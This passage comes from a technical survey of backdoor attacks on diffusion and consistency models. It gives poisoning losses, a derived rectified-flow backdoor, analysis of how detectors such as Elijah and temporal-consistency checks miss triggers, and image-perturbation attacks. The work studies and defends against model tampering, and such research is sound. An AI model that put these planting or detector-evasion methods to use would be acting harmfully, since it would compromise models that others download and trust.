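$$x'_t = a(t)\,y + \rho(t)\,r + \sigma(t)\,z$$

The functions $a$ and $\sigma$ are the model's usual amounts of signal and noise. The function $\rho$ controls how quickly the trigger appears, from nothing in the clean image to full strength at the noisy end.

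The parameter $\zeta$ describes the victim's sampler. It is 1 for the reverse SDE and 0 for the probability flow ODE. With BadDiffusion's shift on a DDPM, a standard sampler moves the image by

$$\left[-\tfrac12\beta x + \tfrac{1+\zeta}{2}\,\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\,\hat z\right]dt$$

plus fresh noise if $\zeta$ is 1, where $\hat z$ is the network's prediction. To reach the target, the drift has to be

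$$\left[-\tfrac12\beta (x-r) + \tfrac{1+\zeta}{2}\,\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]\right]dt$$

Setting the two equal gives the prediction that the attacker has to train:

$$\hat z = \mathbb{E}[z\mid x] + \frac{\sigma}{1+\zeta}\;r$$

With $\zeta=1$ the extra term is $\tfrac12\sigma r$, as in BadDiffusion. With $\zeta=0$ it is $\sigma r$, twice as large, because the ODE gives the predicted noise half the weight that the SDE does. The trigger term in the network's output therefore has to be twice as large to shift the sample by the same amount.

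For NCSN, the same calculation gives

$$\hat z = \mathbb{E}[z\mid x] + \frac{1}{1+\zeta}\,\frac{d\rho}{d\sigma}\;r$$

The attack method thus transfers from DDPM to NCSN, with a new coefficient for the trigger, because the same equation describes both models. The derivation does not depend on whether the networks make similar errors.

### What happens when the victim changes the sampler

A network makes only one prediction for each input, so with a given trigger it can't satisfy both values of $\zeta$. Chou and colleagues tested this on a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10, with a stop sign as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. They poisoned 20 percent of the examples and sampled with DDIM, whose setting $\eta$ controls the randomness, from none ($\eta=0$) to full ($\eta=1$). The errors in the table are mean squared differences from the hat. Images from a model without a backdoor have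 an error of about 0.24. The second column lists the required multiple of $\sigma r$, calculated from the formula above with $\zeta=\eta^2$.

| Randomness $\eta$ | Correction needed | Error with BadDiffusion (supplies 0.5) | Error with VillanDiffusion for $\zeta=0$ (supplies 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
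| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

BadDiffusion works only with the fully random sampler. VillanDiffusion, when trained for deterministic samplers, still works with a little randomness but fails with a lot. Neither works at $\eta=0.8$. BadDiffusion also failed on the other deterministic samplers that Chou and colleagues tried, with errors of about 0.235 for the hat, whereas VillanDiffusion's errors were 0.0001 or less.

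If the network keeps responding to triggered images as it did in training, the factor of two leaves the wrong amount of trigger in the image during sampling. On the standard DDPM schedule, a poisoned image should contain $0.9r$ when $\bar\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.01. If the victim runs a BadDiffusion model with the ODE, the network cancels too little of the trigger at each step, so the image contains about $2.3r$ by then. If the victim runs a VillanDiffusion model for $\zeta=0$ with the reverse SDE, the network cancels too much, and almost none of the trigger is left. Either way, the network receives images unlike the poisoned examples from its training, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the hat.

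Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, found the same failure independently. When they ran a BadDiffusion model with DDIM, the triggered noise no longer led to the target. They show this in sample images without error figures, so the table above is better evidence. Their own training loss starts from DDIM's deterministic steps, and for small steps its trigger coefficient tends to $\sigma$, which is VillanDiffusion's value for $\zeta=0$. Their backdoor still worked, with an average error of 0.003, when they switched to DPM-Solver, a fast deterministic sampler.

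These results support the view that the sampler matters, and the shared equation predicts why. The backdoor fails because the attacker solved for the wrong value of $\zeta$, not because of differences between networks, since there is only one network. An attacker who knows which sampler the victim will use can solve for the right value. It may also be possible to cover both kinds of sampler. Li and colleagues planted two triggers with different targets in one model, so an attacker could try one trigger for random samplers and another for deterministic ones.

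Li and colleagues also show that a trigger can be faint. They optimise it to change each value of the starting noise by at most 0.2, which is hard to see in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, however, such a trigger can have a Euclidean length of 11. This shifts the noise by 11 standard deviations, so the network can easily tell triggered noise from ordinary noise even though a person can't.

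### Results on DDPM, latent models and NCSN

Chou and colleagues tested VillanDiffusion on three kinds of model. The table gives representative results. UniPC is another fast deterministic sampler. The FID column compares ordinary images from the model before and after the attack.

| Model and data | Trigger and target | Share poisoned | Sampler | Error from target | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
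| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign, hat | 5% | UniPC | 0.025 | 11.2 → 8.9 |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign, hat | 20% | UniPC | 0.0001 | 11.2 → 9.0 |
| DDPM, CelebA-HQ faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 30% | UniPC | 0.0007 | 13.9 → 22.4 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 70% | UniPC | 0.372 | 23.4 → 24.0 |
| Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | Eyeglasses, cat | 90% | UniPC | 0.0003 | 23.4 → 23.0 |
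| NCSN, CIFAR-10 | Stop sign, hat | 10% | Predictor and corrector | 0.107 | 10.9 → 12.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the DDPM backdoor is very effective and hard to notice from image quality. The FID improves, probably because the attack includes further training on clean images. With a stop-sign trigger and a hat as the target, deterministic samplers such as UniPC give a worse FID than the original model only when about 90 percent of the examples are poisoned. But with a grey box as both trigger and target, poisoning 90 percent of the examples raised UniPC's FID from 11 to 31.

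The evidence across samplers is weaker than it looks. Chou and colleagues list ten deterministic samplers for CIFAR-10, but in most results columns six of them have identical scores to the last digit, and another three also match each other. Different numerical methods would rarely agree so exactly, so the ten may amount to only three separate tests. The samplers do differ on the larger face images. With the stop sign, the hat and 30 percent poisoning, most had errors below 0.01, but the third-order version of DPM-Solver had an error of 0.234, only slightly below the clean model's 0.252. Each face experiment was run only once.

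The latent model needed a much higher poisoning rate. With the eyeglasses trigger and cat target, poisoning 70 percent of the examples had almost no effect, but poisoning 90 percent worked nearly perfectly. With the stop sign trigger and hat target, the same jump came between 50 and 70 percent. The shift in the noise follows the same formula as in pixel space, so the formula doesn't explain the high threshold. It is also hard to attribute the threshold to the encoder because the training settings differed too.

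The result is much weaker for NCSN, the most important case for transfer between families. To strengthen the backdoor, Chou and colleagues added examples that contained only the trigger. When the number of these examples was 70 percent of the size of the data set, they reported a success rate of about 70 percent. The average error was 0.107, roughly what one would expect if 55 percent of the outputs were perfect hats and the rest were ordinary images. Raising the poisoning rate from 5 to 30 percent made almost no difference. Adding ten times as many trigger-only examples lowered the error only to about 0.10 and raised the FID to between 17 and 18.

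Chou and colleagues trained this NCSN themselves and fine-tuned it at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the DDPM, so the backdoor may have needed more training. They also tested only one pair of trigger and target, which may have affected the result.

The sampler may also hinder the attack. NCSN's corrector adjusts the image at a fixed noise level, where there is no shift to undo, so it needs the true score of the poisoned images. The predictor needs a score with the trigger correction added. If the network outputs the score the predictor needs, the corrector will therefore use the wrong score and remove some of the trigger from the image. Running the same backdoored NCSN with only the predictor would test this explanation.

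Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later reused VillanDiffusion's training procedure in *UIBDiffusion*, applying it to DDPM, latent and NCSN models but replacing the visible trigger with a faint pattern. They make the pattern by training a generator to fool an image classifier, so this step requires no access to a diffusion model. They call the trigger model-agnostic because the same pattern can be used for every diffusion model. This is still method transfer, because the attacker has to train each model to respond to the pattern.

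### Triggers in the prompt or the picture

The dependence on $\zeta$ arises because the trigger shifts the noise. Some attacks put the trigger elsewhere. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a chosen word in the prompt produces the target. For a poisoned example they add ordinary noise to the target and train the network to predict that noise, given a caption $c'$ that contains the trigger word:

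$$\left\|z - \hat z\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z,\;t,\;c'\right)\right\|^2$$

This loss has no correction term, so nothing in it is specific to random or deterministic samplers. The trigger changes the score that the network estimates, and every sampler uses that score. However, the attack depends on the choice of trigger word. Chou and colleagues leave the text encoder unchanged, so the word has to alter the encoded caption enough for the network to detect the difference. The made-up word "mignneko" worked on both of their data sets, whereas "anonymous" worked with captions for faces but poorly with captions for Pokémon pictures.

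Li and colleagues hide a trigger in the picture a user asks a model to edit. Their inpainting model fills in the masked region normally for a clean picture, but produces the hat regardless of the prompt when the visible part contains a pattern that changes each value by at most 0.04. The loss again uses ordinary noise. Fine-tuning took five passes over about 10,000 images, and the FID rose only from 1.00 to 1.01.

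Backdoors of this kind should carry over more easily to other samplers and model families because the attacker doesn't have to alter the noising process. They are also the more realistic threat to text-to-image systems, where users write the prompt but rarely supply the starting noise.

### A backdoor for consistency models

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024), in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*, argue that the earlier procedures do not cover consistency models. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion derive their losses from the sampler's small reverse steps and train a network to predict noise. Consistency models have neither the small steps nor that training task. They can also learn without a diffusion teacher, so an attacker can't rely on a poisoned teacher to pass on the backdoor. In the latest version of the paper (February 2025), Wang and Kantarcioglu also object that VillanDiffusion gives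 no explicit correction term for an arbitrary noise schedule.

Their own attack changes the noisy training images from $x+tz$ to

$$x'_t = y + tR + tz$$

where $R$ is the trigger and $y$ the target. They then use the ordinary consistency loss on pairs of these images:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\;d\!\left(h_\theta(y+t'R+t'z,\,t'),\;h_{\theta^-}(y+tR+tz,\,t)\right)\right]$$

As before, $t'$ is the higher noise level and $t$ the lower one. For triggered inputs, the boundary condition sets the output to the target instead of a training image. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise before scaling it up.

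Besides the usual box and eyeglasses, Wang and Kantarcioglu use a fixed sample of Gaussian noise as a trigger. Fresh noise still looks like noise after this trigger is added. But a standard Gaussian sample with 3,072 values has a length of about 55, so the trigger shifts the mean of the noise by about 55 standard deviations in the trigger's direction. This gives the network an even clearer signal than the faint patterns of Li and colleagues.

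Wang and Kantarcioglu fine-tune either a pretrained diffusion model or a pretrained consistency model on CIFAR-10. For a smaller set of experiments on faces at 64 by 64 pixels, they provide only sample images. Their poisoning rate is the share of training devoted to the backdoor. They measure the attack's success by the error between 64 generated images and the target, and image quality by the FID of 50,000 ordinary images.

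A poisoning rate of 5 percent was enough to plant the backdoor, whether training started from a diffusion model or a consistency model. Higher rates brought the triggered images closer to the target but made the ordinary ones worse, raising their FID by about 20 percent at a poisoning rate of 40 percent. The best balance was between 5 and 20 percent for the diffusion model and between 5 and 10 percent for the consistency model. The backdoor took longer to learn when training started from the consistency model, but the ordinary images had a lower FID at the same poisoning rate. Other combinations of trigger and target showed a similar pattern. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between rates may be due to chance.

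The 5 percent figure can't be compared directly with the rates for DDPM or NCSN because the triggers, the amount of training and the definition of the rate all differ. It does show that one-step generation doesn't protect a model from backdoors, since a modest amount of poisoning is enough to plant one.

### A new attack or the old one rewritten

Wang and Kantarcioglu's poisoned images, $y+tR+tz$, are a special case of VillanDiffusion's earlier general formula, with $a=1$, $\sigma=t$, $r=TR$ and $\rho=t/T$, where $T$ is the highest noise level. TrojDiff had also already made the trigger grow in proportion to the noise. Apart from its factor $\gamma$, its images match Wang and Kantarcioglu's after the usual conversion from DDPM's scale.

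For NCSN with a deterministic sampler, VillanDiffusion trains the network to predict $z+(d\rho/d\sigma)\,r$, which here equals $z+R$. Subtracting $t$ times this prediction from the noisy image leaves $y$. A noise-predicting network with this older backdoor would therefore give the same clean image as the backdoored consistency model at every noise level.

Wang and Kantarcioglu are right that the loss is different, and an attacker would have to change VillanDiffusion's training program to run it on a consistency model. But the change makes the attack simpler. A diffusion model needs the correction term because a standard sampler combines the network's output with assumptions about the noise that are built into the sampler. A one-step consistency model outputs the image directly, so the attacker can put triggered images into the ordinary loss without changing anything else. Any smooth schedule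 for the trigger would work, because a network that always returns $y$ for triggered inputs makes the two outputs compared in the loss match.

Even the loss starts out close to that of a diffusion model. In the training method that Wang and Kantarcioglu adopt, the lower noise level is zero at first and gradually approaches the higher one. While it is zero, the network learns to recover the clean image from a noisy one, or the target from a triggered one. This is a denoiser's task, and the pretrained diffusion model can already recover clean images from noisy ones.

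The attack is therefore best described as the old one with a new loss. It is good evidence for method transfer, because an existing idea worked on another model family after a small and predictable change. It provides no evidence about direct transfer, since the attacker trained the trigger into the consistency model itself.

Changing the sampler might matter here too, because the fresh noise a user adds between the steps of multistep consistency sampling contains no trigger. If the user adds only a little noise, the second step will probably return the target again, but if the noise is strong enough to hide the target, the model should produce an ordinary image. Wang and Kantarcioglu give no separate results for this case, which would be easy to test with their models.

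The same substitution gives a backdoor for rectified flow. Replacing the noise $z$ by $z+R$ and the clean image by $y$ gives

$$x'_s = (1-s)\,y + s\,(z+R), \qquad v = z+R-y$$

where $v$ is the velocity that the network should learn. Dividing the noisy image by $1-s$ turns it into Wang and Kantarcioglu's poisoned image at noise level $t=s/(1-s)$. The usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic and follows this velocity directly, so no further correction is necessary. If the victim used a random sampler instead, its score term would rest on the assumption that the noise is centred on zero, and the problem with BadDiffusion would return in a new form. This is a calculation and not an experiment, and it leaves open how much poisoning a large flow-matching model would need.

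### Passing a backdoor through distillation

An attacker might backdoor a consistency model indirectly, by publishing a backdoored diffusion model that someone else then distils. This would be the closest thing to direct transfer for a backdoor. There appears to be no published test of whether a backdoor in a diffusion model survives consistency distillation.

The distillation loss does little to pass a backdoor from teacher to student, because it uses the teacher only on clean images with ordinary noise. If the trigger is in the noise, the teacher never receives a triggered input, so even a student that copied its outputs perfectly would learn nothing about the trigger from them.

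The student could still inherit the backdoor through its initial weights, since consistency distillation usually starts from a copy of the teacher. Li and colleagues provide a hint that this is possible. After they fine-tuned a backdoored diffusion model on all the clean CIFAR-10 images for five epochs, the triggered outputs still had an average error of only 0.007. But distillation changes the network's task as well as its weights, and it can take much longer. Wang and Kantarcioglu used about 3 million images, equivalent to some 60 passes over CIFAR-10, to turn a diffusion model into a consistency model.

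An attacker who could also add triggered noise to the distillation data would be much more likely to succeed. The kind of backdoor would then matter, because distillation follows the teacher's probability flow ODE. A teacher with VillanDiffusion's backdoor for $\zeta=0$ would guide the student towards the target, but BadDiffusion's backdoor would misdirect the student, as it does a deterministic sampler.

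Among image classifiers, *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports attack success of 99 to 100 percent in CIFAR-10 students, but the attack works by poisoning the distillation data. Among language models, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary backdoors mostly fail to reach the student because their triggers are too rare in the distillation text. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) put triggers in 5 percent of the prompts and found that in two of three model families, the teacher added little to what students could learn from those examples alone.

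If the analogy holds, a trigger in the noise would seldom survive consistency distillation on clean data, except through the copied weights. A trigger word in a prompt might survive more often, because someone distilling a text-to-image model on a large set of captions could include the word by accident. A researcher could separate the effect of the copied weights from that of the distillation data by distilling the same backdoored teacher twice, once into a student initialised with the teacher's weights and once into a randomly initialised student, and then giving both students the original trigger.

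## Whether backdoor detection carries over

Ordinary images from a downloaded model rarely reveal a backdoor, and nobody can try every possible trigger. The main detectors therefore use trigger inversion, an optimization that searches for a pattern that acts like a trigger. It requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the attack. Researchers have used it successfully on DDPMs, NCSNs and latent models. There is less evidence that it works on consistency models, and some detectors rely on assumptions that don't hold for one-step models.

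### Searching for a preserved shift

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, proposed the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. A trigger in the starting noise shifts the average input, and the sampler can reach the backdoor target only if the network preserves a related shift from step to step. Elijah assumes that this shift is always a multiple of the trigger. For a candidate trigger $\tau$ and a network $M$, the condition is

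$$\mathbb{E}[M(x_t+\lambda_t\tau,\,t)]-\mathbb{E}[M(x_t,\,t)]=\lambda_{t-1}\,\tau$$

where $x_t$ is a clean noisy image and $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the shift at step $t$. At the noisiest step, $T$, the input is ordinary Gaussian noise $z$ and the trigger has full strength. A network that predicts noise outputs zero on average for ordinary noise, so the second term disappears. Elijah therefore minimises

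$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}[M(z+\tau,\,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\right\|$$

with $\lambda=0.5$, the value that worked best on a sample of models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a random pattern $\tau$.
2. Add $\tau$ to a batch of noise samples, run the network once on each at the noisiest step, and average the outputs.
3. Adjust $\tau$ by gradient descent to bring the average closer to $\lambda\tau$, and repeat from step 2.
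4. Generate 16 images from noise containing the final $\tau$, and measure how much they differ from each other and how noisy they look.

A backdoored model should produce nearly identical images in the last step. A small classifier, trained on clean models and on models backdoored by other attacks, labels the model as clean or backdoored.

To remove a backdoor, Elijah fine-tunes the network until its output for $z+\tau$ matches a frozen copy's output for $z$. This alone disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on a tenth of the clean data. Images generated by the backdoored model worked equally well in place of the clean data.

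Elijah was tested on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. These included DDPM, NCSN and latent diffusion models, and the attacks were BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Detection accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent in every group. Elijah eliminated the backdoor from the DDPMs and latent diffusion models. On NCSN, it cut the attack's success rate by 96 percent and raised the FID by 17 percent.

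The tests on 13 samplers provide little evidence about whether detection depends on the sampler. The search runs the network only at the noisiest step and uses no sampler until it generates the 16 images. Eight of the eleven deterministic samplers also have identical scores for detection, removal and image quality.

### Why the search can miss a trigger

Later researchers could not fully reproduce these results. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reran Elijah on models backdoored by VillanDiffusion. Elijah's detection accuracy was 62 percent for DDPMs with deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10 and 50 percent for latent models. It was 100 percent for NCSN and for DDPMs trained on faces, but the triggers Elijah found produced the target only 12 percent of the time on NCSN and never on the face models.

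The attack formulas suggest a reason. At DDPM's noisiest step, less than 1 percent of the image's strength remains, so the ideal noise prediction nearly equals the input. For the input $z+\tau$, a clean network should therefore output $\tau$ on average. A backdoored network that detects its trigger $r$ subtracts $r$ to recover the true noise, then adds the attack's correction, which is $\tfrac12 r$ for BadDiffusion and $r$ for VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers.

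| Network | Average output for $z+\tau$ | Elijah's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $\tau$ | $\tfrac12\|\tau\|$ |
| BadDiffusion, $\tau$ near $r$ | $\tau-\tfrac12 r$ | $\tfrac12\|\tau-r\|$ |
| VillanDiffusion for deterministic samplers, $\tau$ near $r$ | $\tau$ | $\tfrac12\|\tau\|$ |

With BadDiffusion, the loss falls to zero at the true trigger, so the search can find it. With VillanDiffusion, the ideal backdoored network gives the same output as a clean one at this step, so the search can't find the trigger whatever the value of $\lambda$.

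This calculation fits the useless triggers in the rerun, but it doesn't explain the near-perfect accuracy that An and colleagues reported for the same attack. Real networks depart from the ideal on inputs shifted this far from their training data, and those departures may still distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. If so, Elijah's accuracy depends on how the models were trained, which could explain why the laboratories got different results.

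### Cancelling the unknown correction

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoid having to guess $\lambda$. They add the same candidate trigger to two inputs with different noise, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and minimise

$$\left\|\left[M(x_1)-z_1\right]-\left[M(x_2)-z_2\right]\right\|$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two triggered inputs. If the attack adds some multiple of the trigger to the network's output, that multiple appears in both brackets and cancels. A small reward for a longer $\tau$ keeps the search away from zero. The search begins in the noisiest 1 percent of steps, where the unknown target hardly affects the input and random noise can stand in for it. A second stage runs a ten-step sampler from the candidate trigger to estimate the target, then refines the trigger.

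TERD classifies a model by the trigger recovered from it, without using generated images. For most attacks, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and ordinary noise, which is $\tau_i^2/2$ for each value $\tau_i$ of the trigger. The average of these divergences is high for a trigger that covers the whole image, and their variance is high for a small patch. Both should be low for a clean model. TERD can also use the recovered trigger to screen individual inputs, by rejecting starting noise that is more probable with the trigger than without it. A rough estimate of the trigger is enough for this, provided its error is clearly smaller than the trigger.

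Mo and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy in all their main tests at detecting backdoors in both models and individual inputs. The tests covered DDPM, latent diffusion, the later diffusion model EDM, a score-based model and a consistency model. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they used 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. When they reran Elijah on EDM models with VillanDiffusion's backdoor, it wrongly flagged 97 percent of the clean models.

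TERD's results involve both kinds of transfer. The trigger search has to run again on each model, so its success is method transfer. The rule that classifies the search's output, however, transferred directly. Mo and colleagues trained it on 5 clean models and 50 models with a single BadDiffusion backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other attacks, data sets and model families.

TERD's success on other families does not follow from the shared equation, because TERD relies on network errors, which could easily differ between families. For a perfect clean network at the noisiest step, $M(z+\tau)-z$ is almost exactly $\tau$ whatever the noise, so TERD's first loss would be close to zero for every candidate. The search separates clean models from backdoored ones only because real clean networks handle shifted noise badly.

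The consistency result is encouraging but hard to assess, because it is an average over six configurations of VillanDiffusion and Mo and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the attack or their loss to a consistency model. They also did not test the consistency backdoor of Wang and Kantarcioglu.

An attacker can try to evade TERD with a weaker trigger. When Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, detection got worse, but so did the quality of the model's ordinary images. At that strength, triggered and ordinary noise overlap so much that the network confuses them.

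### Searching for identical outputs

Diff-Cleanse runs the whole sampler and searches for a shift in the starting noise that makes the outputs alike, as judged by a pretrained image encoder. It flags the model if enough of the resulting images are near-duplicates. The method makes no assumption about how the trigger passes through the network.

Clean models also have patterns that make their outputs collapse, usually to a flat colour or random noise. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises images with extremely low or high entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. Without this penalty, its accuracy fell to between 51 and 75 percent, depending on the attack.

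Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The table compares the detection accuracies.

| Defence | DDPM | Latent diffusion | NCSN or other score-based | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah, original tests | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Elijah, rerun by Jiang and colleagues | 62–100% | 50% | 100% | Not tested |
| TERD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
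| Diff-Cleanse | 97–100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The triggers that Diff-Cleanse found on NCSN produced the target 88 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Elijah's. This is better evidence of transfer than accuracy alone, because it shows the search found a working trigger.

To remove the backdoor, Diff-Cleanse deletes the 1 to 2 percent of the network's channels that matter most for triggered inputs and least for clean ones, then fine-tunes the rest. This reduced the attack's success rate by 94 percent on NCSN and by 96 percent on latent models. FID rose by 3.6 and 3.8 points, respectively.

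### Triggers in the prompt

All three methods search for a shift in the starting noise, so they can't find a trigger word in a prompt. Mo and colleagues exclude such attacks as easy to counter, for example by cleaning the text encoder, but more recent results suggest the attacks are harder to counter than that.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares nine attacks, including several that change only part of the picture. EvilEdit, one of these, modifies a few of the weights that connect the prompt to the image. It needs no training data and took 17 seconds to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat when a triggered prompt asked for a dog. The replacement worked in 61 percent of images, and about 85 percent of the other requested content remained. The benchmark tests Elijah and TERD only on a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10, so its results can't show whether either defence works on other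 model families.

Detectors that look for unusually similar outputs are less reliable against backdoors that change only part of the picture, because the rest still varies. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested UFID, a detector that slightly perturbs an input and checks whether the outputs stay unusually alike. Its accuracy was 92 percent against VillanDiffusion's prompt trigger, which always produces the same picture, but only 54 percent against EvilEdit, which changes only part of it.

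Their own detector, based on what they call temporal noise consistency, looks at the sampling process instead. At each step it measures

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}\left(\hat z_t,\,\hat z_{t-1}\right)$$

the mean squared difference between the noise predictions at two neighbouring steps. With a clean prompt, the difference at each step stays close to its usual value. A trigger pushes the image towards the backdoor target and causes a jump. The detector learns the normal range at each step from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt that leaves it. An auditor needs the noise predictions but not the weights.

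On Stable Diffusion 1.4, detection accuracy was between 91 and 96 percent for three of the five attacks. The two hardest attacks to detect in these tests were EvilEdit, at 74 percent, and a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on a few pictures of one subject, at 75 percent. On the larger model SDXL, these two figures fell to 66 and 68 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested detection against an attacker who trains the model to keep neighbouring predictions close together. This training made detection less accurate but made the model's images much worse, with or without the trigger.

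The detector works with different samplers and with 20 to 500 steps. The idea also transferred to Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model, but Wang and colleagues had to replace the original formula with one that measures the change in the noisy image itself. Accuracy was then 77 and 85 percent for two versions of one attack.

### What changes with a one-step model

The following assessment of consistency models is reasoning from the formulas, apart from TERD's reported test. It assumes Wang and Kantarcioglu's backdoor.

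| Detector | What it assumes | Does a one-step consistency model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | The trigger shifts the output by a multiple of itself | No |
| TERD | The trigger's effect on the output is the same for any noise | Yes, if the loss compares images |
| Diff-Cleanse | The trigger makes the outputs alike | Yes |
| Temporal noise consistency | The sampler takes many neighbouring steps | No |

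Elijah's version for networks that don't predict noise subtracts the average output for ordinary noise. In a consistency model, the trigger changes the average output from the average training image to the target. If the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the target is a cat, the result of the subtraction looks like a cat minus an average face and is unrelated to the eyeglasses.

Converting the output to a noise prediction doesn't solve the problem. Sampling starts from the input $80(z+\tau)$, so the prediction implied by the consistency model's output $h$ is

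$$\frac{80(z+\tau)-h}{80}=z+\tau-\frac{h}{80}$$

Pixel values lie between −1 and 1, so the last term is at most 0.0125 per pixel. The prediction shifts by almost exactly $\tau$ for any candidate, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Elijah's search would therefore shrink every candidate towards zero.

TERD's loss adapts more naturally. A consistency model aims to output a clean image, and for triggered inputs that image is always the target. With the image in place of the noise as the quantity to predict, the loss becomes

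$$\left\|h\left(80(z_1+\tau)\right)-h\left(80(z_2+\tau)\right)\right\|$$

This method searches for a shift that makes different noise samples produce the same image, as does Diff-Cleanse. Both methods should take less compute on a consistency model, because the gradient passes through the network only once. With a DDPM, Diff-Cleanse has to run a 50-step or 1,000-step sampler each time it tests a candidate shift.

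If the search succeeds, Wang and Kantarcioglu's least noticeable trigger, a fixed sample of Gaussian noise, might be one of the easiest to flag. Its values have a variance of 1, so TERD's average divergence would be about 0.5, compared with less than 0.1 for a patch of 14 by 14 pixels with values of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Temporal noise consistency can't be measured when the sampler takes only one step, because there are no successive steps to compare. A defender could run the network at several noise levels along one trajectory and compare the outputs, but the backdoor's training loss already makes them agree at neighbouring noise levels. Ordinary consistency training would therefore hide the backdoor from this detector, whereas in a diffusion model the attacker had to sacrifice image quality to hide it.

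Elijah's method for removing a backdoor should transfer more easily than its search for the trigger. The removal loss only requires the network's output for triggered noise to match a frozen copy's output for ordinary noise, a goal that makes sense whether the network predicts noise or images. A defender could therefore find the trigger with Diff-Cleanse and remove the backdoor with Elijah's loss.

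## Whether perturbed images carry over

Direct transfer matters more for perturbed images than for backdoors, because anyone can upload a perturbed photograph to an ordinary image editor, while a backdoor trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with. In most tests, perturbed images transfer between latent diffusion models that share an encoder. They fail on pixel-space models and on commercial editors. The attack methods also work on flow-matching editors, but the usual ones fail on pixel-space diffusion models, even though these obey the same SDE as latent ones.

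### Two losses

Most of these attacks use one of two losses. PhotoGuard's encoder attack changes the photograph so that its compressed version resembles that of another picture. AdvDM, a method from 2023, attacks the denoising network instead. It adds ordinary noise to the compressed photograph, has the network predict that noise, and looks for the perturbation that makes the prediction as wrong as possible:

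$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_S(x+\delta),\qquad L_S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left\|\hat z\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z,\;t\right)-z\right\|_2^2$$

AdvDM adjusts the photograph to raise the model's ordinary training loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. Each gradient passes through the network only once, so AdvDM needs much less memory than PhotoGuard's diffusion attack. The attacker draws new noise and a new noise level at every step, so the perturbation has to raise the loss on average across many draws.

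Mist, another 2023 method, combines the two losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_S(x+\delta)-\lambda\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(y)\right\|_2^2$$

The target $y$ is a picture of a repeating pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the encoder term.

Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, write the denoising loss as an error in the score. The two versions differ only by a factor of $\sigma^2$, so an attacker can compute the loss for any model that estimates the score, including NCSN. For a pixel-space model, the attacker leaves out the encoder. A consistency model outputs a clean image rather than a noise prediction, so the attacker could instead try to push that image away from the original photograph. The shared equation makes the procedure easy to rerun on another model, but it doesn't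 guarantee that a higher loss will spoil the edits.

### Pixel-space models resist the usual attacks

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, reran the denoising attack on three latent and three pixel-space models, using full access to each model to compute new perturbations for it. They then edited the photographs with SDEdit, which adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. The table gives the FID of the edited images at three perturbation budgets.

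| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

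The attack ruined the edits made by every latent model but hardly affected those made by the pixel-space models. This is a failure of method transfer, since no perturbed image had to work on a model other than the one it was made for. In the example images, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a later version of Mist also failed on pixel-space models.

DiT and Guided Diffusion are the closest comparison because both were trained on ImageNet. At the largest budget, FID rose by 89 for DiT and by 1 for Guided Diffusion. DiT uses a Transformer and Guided Diffusion uses a U-Net, but the latent U-Nets of Stable Diffusion were just as vulnerable as DiT, so the type of network doesn't explain the difference.

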